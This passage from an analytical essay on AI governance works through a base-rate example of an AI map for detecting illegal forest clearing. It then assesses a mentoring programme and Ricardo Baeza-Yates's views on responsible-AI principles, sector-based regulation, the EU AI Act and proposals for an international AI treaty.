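A hypothetical example shows why the same accuracy can be adequate for one purpose and not for the other. Suppose the state checks 10,000 plots of land, and owners have illegally cut down trees on 500 of them. If the model is right 80% of the time about both cleared and uncleared plots, it correctly flags 400 of the 500 cleared plots but also flags 1,900 of the 9,500 uncleared ones. If the state fined the owner of every flagged plot, 83% of the fines would go to innocent people.

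If illegal clearing doubles the next year, to 1,000 plots, the model flags 800 of these and 1,800 of the others, so the total rises from 2,300 to 2,600. With N plots, of which C are cleared, the expected number of flags is 0.8C + 0.2(N − C), or 0.2N + 0.6C. An analyst who knows the error rates can use this formula to calculate from the two totals that clearing rose from 500 to 1,000 plots, without knowing which plots the owners cleared. This works only if the error rates stay the same. If a dry year made healthy forest look cleared, the state might conclude that clearing had increased when it hadn't.

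A more accurate model would help, but the state would still need someone to inspect a plot before issuing a fine, and owners would need a way to appeal. As a project like this grows, another department may start using the map for decisions its makers never intended. Baeza-Yates is listed as a mentor, but that alone doesn't show that the advice the Jalisco team received came from him.

### The 2024 expansion and what the cases can show

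Howson reports that the programme grew to 21 teams from eleven countries in 2024. Thirteen teams were in a new track for sub-Saharan Africa, which Canada's International Development Research Centre funded. Their projects included a chatbot to encourage HIV testing among young Kenyans, software that detects diseases in crop leaves, and a way to weigh fish without disturbing them. The organisers created the track because African teams often have less access to data and computing power, and because systems developed elsewhere often fail to reflect African languages and cultures.

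Howson found that many of the teams generally understood privacy and accuracy but knew less about other risks, such as violations of rights or a poor fit with local culture. They also tended to look for technical fixes to problems that were partly social or political. In the Jalisco case, for example, a few more percentage points of accuracy would not have settled when it was fair for the state to fine someone.

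These lessons are plausible, and case studies are a good way to find them, since one case is enough to show that a problem can occur. A mentor working through a project with its developers may notice a risk that no general list of principles would suggest, and other teams can then check for it.

The cases are much weaker evidence that the mentoring worked. The teams volunteered, so they were probably more willing than most to change. The reports rely largely on what the teams and their mentors said about their own work, and both had reason to describe it favourably. In the 2024 African track, two people appear both as mentors and as members of participating teams, though they didn't necessarily mentor their own teams. Above all, there was no comparison group, so a team that improved its handling of personal data during the programme might have done so anyway, because a customer asked or a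 new law came into force.

The recommender project had asked social media companies for this kind of comparison. With 23 applicants for seven places, the organisers could have chosen seven of the suitable teams by lot. A year later, independent reviewers could have assessed those teams and the suitable teams that weren't chosen, without being told which had received mentoring. Seven teams would have been enough to detect only a very large effect, but combining several years of results might have been informative.

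A cheaper step would be to check with the teams which changes had lasted. The Jalisco government would be a good place to start because it sent another team in 2024. This suggests it found the first round worthwhile, though it doesn't show whether the mentoring changed how anyone used the forest map.

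## Baeza-Yates's views on AI principles, regulation and international bodies

Baeza-Yates seems never to have discussed his opinion of the Partnership at length in public. His interviews in English and Spanish are about bias, regulation and inequality, and no Catalan interview on the subject has turned up. *On Responsible AI. Interview with Ricardo Baeza-Yates* (Zicari, 2022) mentions the Partnership only in a biography after the interview. Baeza-Yates has, however, often given his own views on what rules AI needs. He also co-signed a 2022 report whose last chapter is about why proposals like the Partnership's stall.

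### Why he prefers "responsible" to "trustworthy"

In *An Introduction to Responsible AI* (2023), Baeza-Yates criticizes the term "trustworthy AI" by imagining an airline a century ago selling tickets for "trustworthy aviation". He argues that passengers should have worried, because something that works doesn't need the adjective. He also objects to "ethical AI" because ethics is a human trait, and he admits that responsibility is one too. But the law already holds institutions responsible for what they do, so "responsible" can describe a company without implying that a machine has a conscience. If a self-driving car kills someone, he blames the company that sells the AI.

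Taken literally, his objection to trusting something that is sometimes wrong would also rule out trusting doctors. He made a more interesting argument in a 2025 interview with Graells-Garrido, a former doctoral student, in *De Beauchef a Silicon Valley*. Borrowing a point from the linguist Emily Bender, he said that a search engine that is wrong 1% of the time is worse than one that is wrong half the time, because people stop checking the more accurate one.

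The better engine would give 10 wrong answers out of 1,000, and users who had stopped checking would believe them all. The worse engine would give 500, so its users would have to catch more than 490 to end up better informed. That seems unlikely, so the claim is hard to accept as a general rule. But a low error rate can make the remaining errors more dangerous, especially in medicine.

Defenders of "trustworthy AI" could reply that "trustworthy" means deserving trust, which puts the burden on the developer. Baeza-Yates also wants developers to produce evidence that their systems are reliable, so both sides would probably ask a company for much the same documents.

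### Too many principles

An undated lecture abstract by Baeza-Yates, in *Responsible AI*, names "too many principles" as one of four challenges for the field, along with cultural differences, regulation and people's own cognitive biases. He has added to the pile himself. Baeza-Yates and Matthews (2022), in *Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems*, were the lead authors of nine principles for the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists. The society's US and European policy committees issued them jointly, according to ACM (2022):

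- **Legitimacy and competency:** the organisation has the authority and expertise to build the system, and the system has a scientific basis.
- **Minimising harm:** the organisation looks for possible errors and discrimination and regularly assesses the system's impact.
- **Security and privacy:** developers protect the system and people's data at every stage.
- **Transparency:** developers document how they chose and tested their data and models.
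- **Interpretability and explainability:** managers can explain both the general procedure and a particular decision.
- **Maintainability:** developers keep records of tests and errors, and retrain or replace models when necessary.
- **Contestability and auditability:** people can challenge a decision, and auditors can reconstruct it.
- **Accountability and responsibility:** the organisation answers for the system's decisions even when it can't explain them in detail.
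- **Limiting environmental impacts:** developers estimate carbon emissions and keep them reasonable for the accuracy they need.

The legitimacy principle is the most distinctive, because it concerns whether anyone should build the system at all. Baeza-Yates and Matthews would rule out software that infers personality from photographs of faces, for example, because it has no clear scientific basis.

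Baeza-Yates listed the ACM's nine principles alongside the OECD's from 2019, UNESCO's from 2021 and two other lists in *Responsible AI & AI Governance*, his slides for a February 2026 workshop at the US National Academies. The lists overlap heavily, but the OECD covers transparency and explainability in one principle where the ACM has two, and UNESCO has a principle on adaptive governance involving many parties, which the ACM list lacks. The slides also list four additions for generative AI from June 2023: limits on deployment and use, ownership, control of personal data, and correctability.

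He presents all these principles as instruments that serve more basic values. His model is the Belmont Report, a 1979 American document on the ethics of research with human subjects. In it, informed consent follows from autonomy, the weighing of risks and benefits from the duty to do good and avoid harm, and the fair selection of subjects from justice. On the same slide, he warns "Principles Conflict!", citing the philosopher Cansu Canca.

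### A conflict that a shared list does not settle

Suppose a city uses software to choose which housing-benefit claims to inspect, and each inspection delays payment by a month. Transparency and contestability are reasons to publish the software's rules, so that claimants can spot mistakes and object. Security is a reason to keep them secret, because fraudsters would read them too. The city's analysts expect these results each year (the figures are invented):

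| Who can see the rules | Fraudulent claims caught | Honest claims delayed |
|---|---:|---:|
| City staff only | 300 | 300 |
| Staff and independent auditors | 250 | 200 |
| Everyone | 100 | 100 |

Baeza-Yates and Matthews accept that, in this kind of conflict, the risk of people gaming a system can justify restricting access to qualified individuals, but not preventing all third-party scrutiny. Their position rules out the first option and leaves the other two. Publishing the rules to everyone would spare another 100 honest claimants a month's delay but let another 150 fraudulent claims through.

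Whether this is a good trade-off depends on how much money is at stake and whether the claimants could pay their rent without it. Neither the nine principles nor those of the OECD and UNESCO specify how many undetected frauds are as bad as one delayed payment, so two cities could endorse the same list and make opposite choices. Baeza-Yates and Matthews concede that the choice depends on the specific context, and they leave it to professionals who know the field and consult the people affected.

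Baeza-Yates ties principles to tools to make them more practical. His slides cover a system's life from the first idea through development and operation to the moments "when it fails" and "when it harms". Across these stages he places risk and impact assessments, audits, testing, monitoring tools and sandboxes, in which developers try out a system under controlled conditions. In the housing case, an impact assessment could produce the figures in the table, and a later audit could check whether they had come true. The city would still have to choose, but it would have to do so knowingly and leave a record.

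In 2019, the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt pointed out a weakness in the comparison with medicine. Doctors broadly share the aim of protecting the patient's health and answer to professional bodies that can end their careers, while software developers mostly have no comparable shared aim or professional body. The ACM principles don't fill this gap. Baeza-Yates and Matthews call them "inspirational" and leave liability to the law, adding that market forces alone are unlikely to make companies balance risks to society against their own interests.

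### Regulating sectors instead of AI

Baeza-Yates therefore wants binding law, but he has criticised the EU's AI Act since at least February 2022, when it was still a draft. His main objection is that a law should deal with a problem or an economic sector, whatever technology is involved. He told Romans (2022) that regulating the use of AI is like regulating the uses of a hammer, which can drive a nail or kill someone. He warned Zicari that if laws are written for particular technologies, legislators will soon need separate ones for quantum computing and distributed ledgers.

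When Graells-Garrido asked Baeza-Yates what he would tell Chile's president about an AI strategy, Baeza-Yates advised against copying the EU. He said Chile should regulate by area, such as health or education, and cover all software. He thought this could make the country an international example of responsible AI.

Baeza-Yates's best example of why regulation should cover all software is Horizon, the British Post Office's faulty accounting system. He raised it with Martínez and Gutiérrez in *Mi utopía es que si la IA hace todos los trabajos*, an interview after he won a Chilean national science prize in 2024. By his account, Horizon affected thousands of families, but a law limited to AI would not have covered it because it wasn't AI. Such a law also gives companies a reason to argue that their product isn't AI, a problem he called "a big loophole" in a talk reported in Complexity Science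 Hub's *AI*.

His objection to the Act's four risk categories is weaker. He says risk is a continuous variable, so the categories don't really exist and their boundaries are arbitrary. But legislators often set limits on continuous variables, such as driving speed. His own proposals also need thresholds. The ACM statement recommends "impact tiers", with stricter transparency requirements for systems that have more impact. He also suggested to Zicari that systems that may harm people might need something like the three-phase trials the US Food and Drug Administration requires for medicines, which would mean deciding which systems those are.

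He is more convincing when he says that companies assessing their own risk will be tempted to choose the lowest category. Outside approval would reduce that temptation, though it would be slower and more expensive. He and Romans also argued that a ban on psychologically harmful advertising would be very hard to enforce, since someone would have to stop a harmful advert from reaching, say, a person with diabetes, and that a single set of rules affects multinationals and small firms very differently.

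Regulating by sector works less well for general chatbots. A single product may give medical advice, mark homework and draft contracts, and no health or education regulator is well placed to set rules for the underlying model. The detection proposal that Baeza-Yates co-signed in 2023 would place a duty on the makers of generative models in every sector. He could reply that the proposal addresses the problem of undisclosed machine-made content, but it still regulates one technology. He also recommended China's 2023 rules on generative AI to Martínez and Gutiérrez as something Chile could study and partly copy. The EU Act is more sectoral than the hammer analogy implies, since its high-risk uses include medical devices and some kinds of police work.

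So his position is probably less absolute than it sounds, and he is certainly not hostile to regulation. He told Martínez and Gutiérrez that it is a fallacy that regulation necessarily harms innovation, because good regulation produces the best innovation and prevents the bad kind.

### What the 2022 report's authors learned about getting action

Baeza-Yates co-signed the 2022 report, whose ten authors had spent a year trying to get companies to run their fact-finding study on recommender systems. In the last chapter, Knott and colleagues describe this work as essentially lobbying, for which they were poorly prepared. The Partnership picked its experts mainly for their technical knowledge, and the authors thought these experts needed a better understanding of how governments work. The group's projects on drug discovery and the environment had also moved from technical work to advocacy. The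 authors wanted officials from the relevant departments to take part regularly in projects.

They found that talks went best when someone senior had promised results by a fixed date. For example, the prime ministers of the United Kingdom and New Zealand had committed to announcing something about pilot projects at the Christchurch Call summit, which gave their officials a deadline. The privacy software that the summit then launched had no completion date. Recommendations from an industry forum did have dates, but it wasn't clear that companies felt obliged to follow the recommendations.

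Companies mostly sent lawyers and policy staff to these discussions, although the questions were about how their software worked. Knott and colleagues proposed that engineers first help design a specific pilot for one company and that lawyers then examine it. This order makes sense because a lawyer who is asked whether outsiders may study users in general has good reason to refuse, but can suggest changes to a defined test with named measurements.

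The authors also wanted a regulatory body to sit between companies and governments and run such pilots. They asked whether it should be a group of national agencies or an international body, and who would give an international body legitimacy, but wrote that they had "no answers to these questions." They thought that either kind of body would need a new public science to draw on. Central banks can draw on macroeconomics when they change interest rates, whereas a platform that adjusts its recommender has at best the private insights of its own staff.

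These lessons come from one project, and the authors call their experience of high-level commitments "very limited".

### Criticism and defence of the Partnership

Critics of non-binding AI governance complain that too many bodies do the same work. CELE (2025), a centre for the study of free expression in Buenos Aires, describes warnings and regulatory proposals from scientists, companies, governments and international organisations. The 2022 report contains good evidence of this overlap. Besides the Christchurch Call and the industry forum, Knott and colleagues describe work on platforms' transparency or algorithms by a Danish-led coalition, an EU forum, an American advocacy group and the Global Network Initiative, which consists mainly of technology companies. They knew that the Global Network Initiative had discussed their study internally, but they had no details of the discussion.

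Coordination with the OECD was not much better. All 38 member countries supported a voluntary scheme for platforms to report on extremist content, but as far as Knott and colleagues could tell, the scheme's questionnaire had no questions about recommender systems. The 2024 merger should reduce duplication between the OECD and the Partnership, but not with the other bodies.

The lack of enforcement is a more serious weakness. The Partnership could not hold Twitter to its informal offer to run the fact-finding study, and only EU law gave researchers a right to request platform data.

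The Partnership's membership is also limited to 46 countries, less than a quarter of the UN's 193 members. The 2024 final report of the UN advisory body on AI examined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, including a declaration by the Partnership's ministers. Seven countries had taken part in all of them and 118 in none. Most of the 118 were in the global South, so AI may affect countries that had little say in the rules for it.

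Defenders of these bodies can reply that they supply things binding law needs, such as shared definitions, evidence and contacts. The best example is the definition of AI in the EU's AI Act, which closely follows the OECD's. Without shared definitions, a company could face a different definition of AI in every country.

The OECD also monitors reported AI incidents, and Baeza-Yates uses such data in his talks. One of his February 2026 slides gives 2,410 incidents for the United States and 335 for China. Press coverage probably explains much of the difference, but regulators can use even imperfect records to see where to look. As for contacts, the New Zealand government arranged the social media project's first meeting with a company, and the Partnership had a place on the steering group of the Danish-led coalition.

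This is a reasonable defence of the OECD but a weaker one of the Partnership. The OECD produced the definition and monitors incidents, while the Partnership's contacts did not lead to the intended study.

### The case for a treaty

Some critics want an international agency with legal powers. IHU (2024), a Brazilian institute, says experts increasingly support an "International Data-Based Systems Agency". It also reports that The Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, want a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. The Elders encourage governments to ask the UN General Assembly to have its International Law Commission draft a treaty.

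A treaty could oblige governments to admit inspectors, which the Partnership can't do, and countries outside the existing groups could help write it. But it would work only if the countries with the leading AI companies joined. AI would also be harder to inspect than nuclear programs, because enriching uranium takes a large plant, while anyone can copy a finished AI model onto a disk.

The UN has meanwhile started a softer process, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose first meeting was due to take place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Civil-society groups and universities from Latin America and the Caribbean prepared a joint position for the meeting, *Una gobernanza de la IA justa, soberana e inclusiva* (2026).

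Two months later, in the El Mercurio interview that Grupo de Diarios América republished, Baeza-Yates said that AI was making a few people rich while those who suffered from it were mostly poor. He doubted this would change without coordinated global action, and agreed with Bill Gates that there was none at present. The published interview mentions neither the Partnership nor the Geneva dialogue, but he apparently doesn't count either as coordinated action.

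He therefore agrees with the treaty's supporters that the problem needs a worldwide response and, like them, has recommended human rights as a basis for regulation. In 2022 he told Romans that Europe should not lead, because individualism and traces of colonialism keep it from thinking in terms of all humanity, which is an argument for a wider forum. But he has not publicly backed a treaty or a UN agency. The newspaper asked him about Gates's proposal that the countries with the main AI developers start agreeing on common rules, and those countries are a much smaller group than the UN. An agency for AI alone would also fit poorly with his view that the law should regulate problems and leave the technology open.
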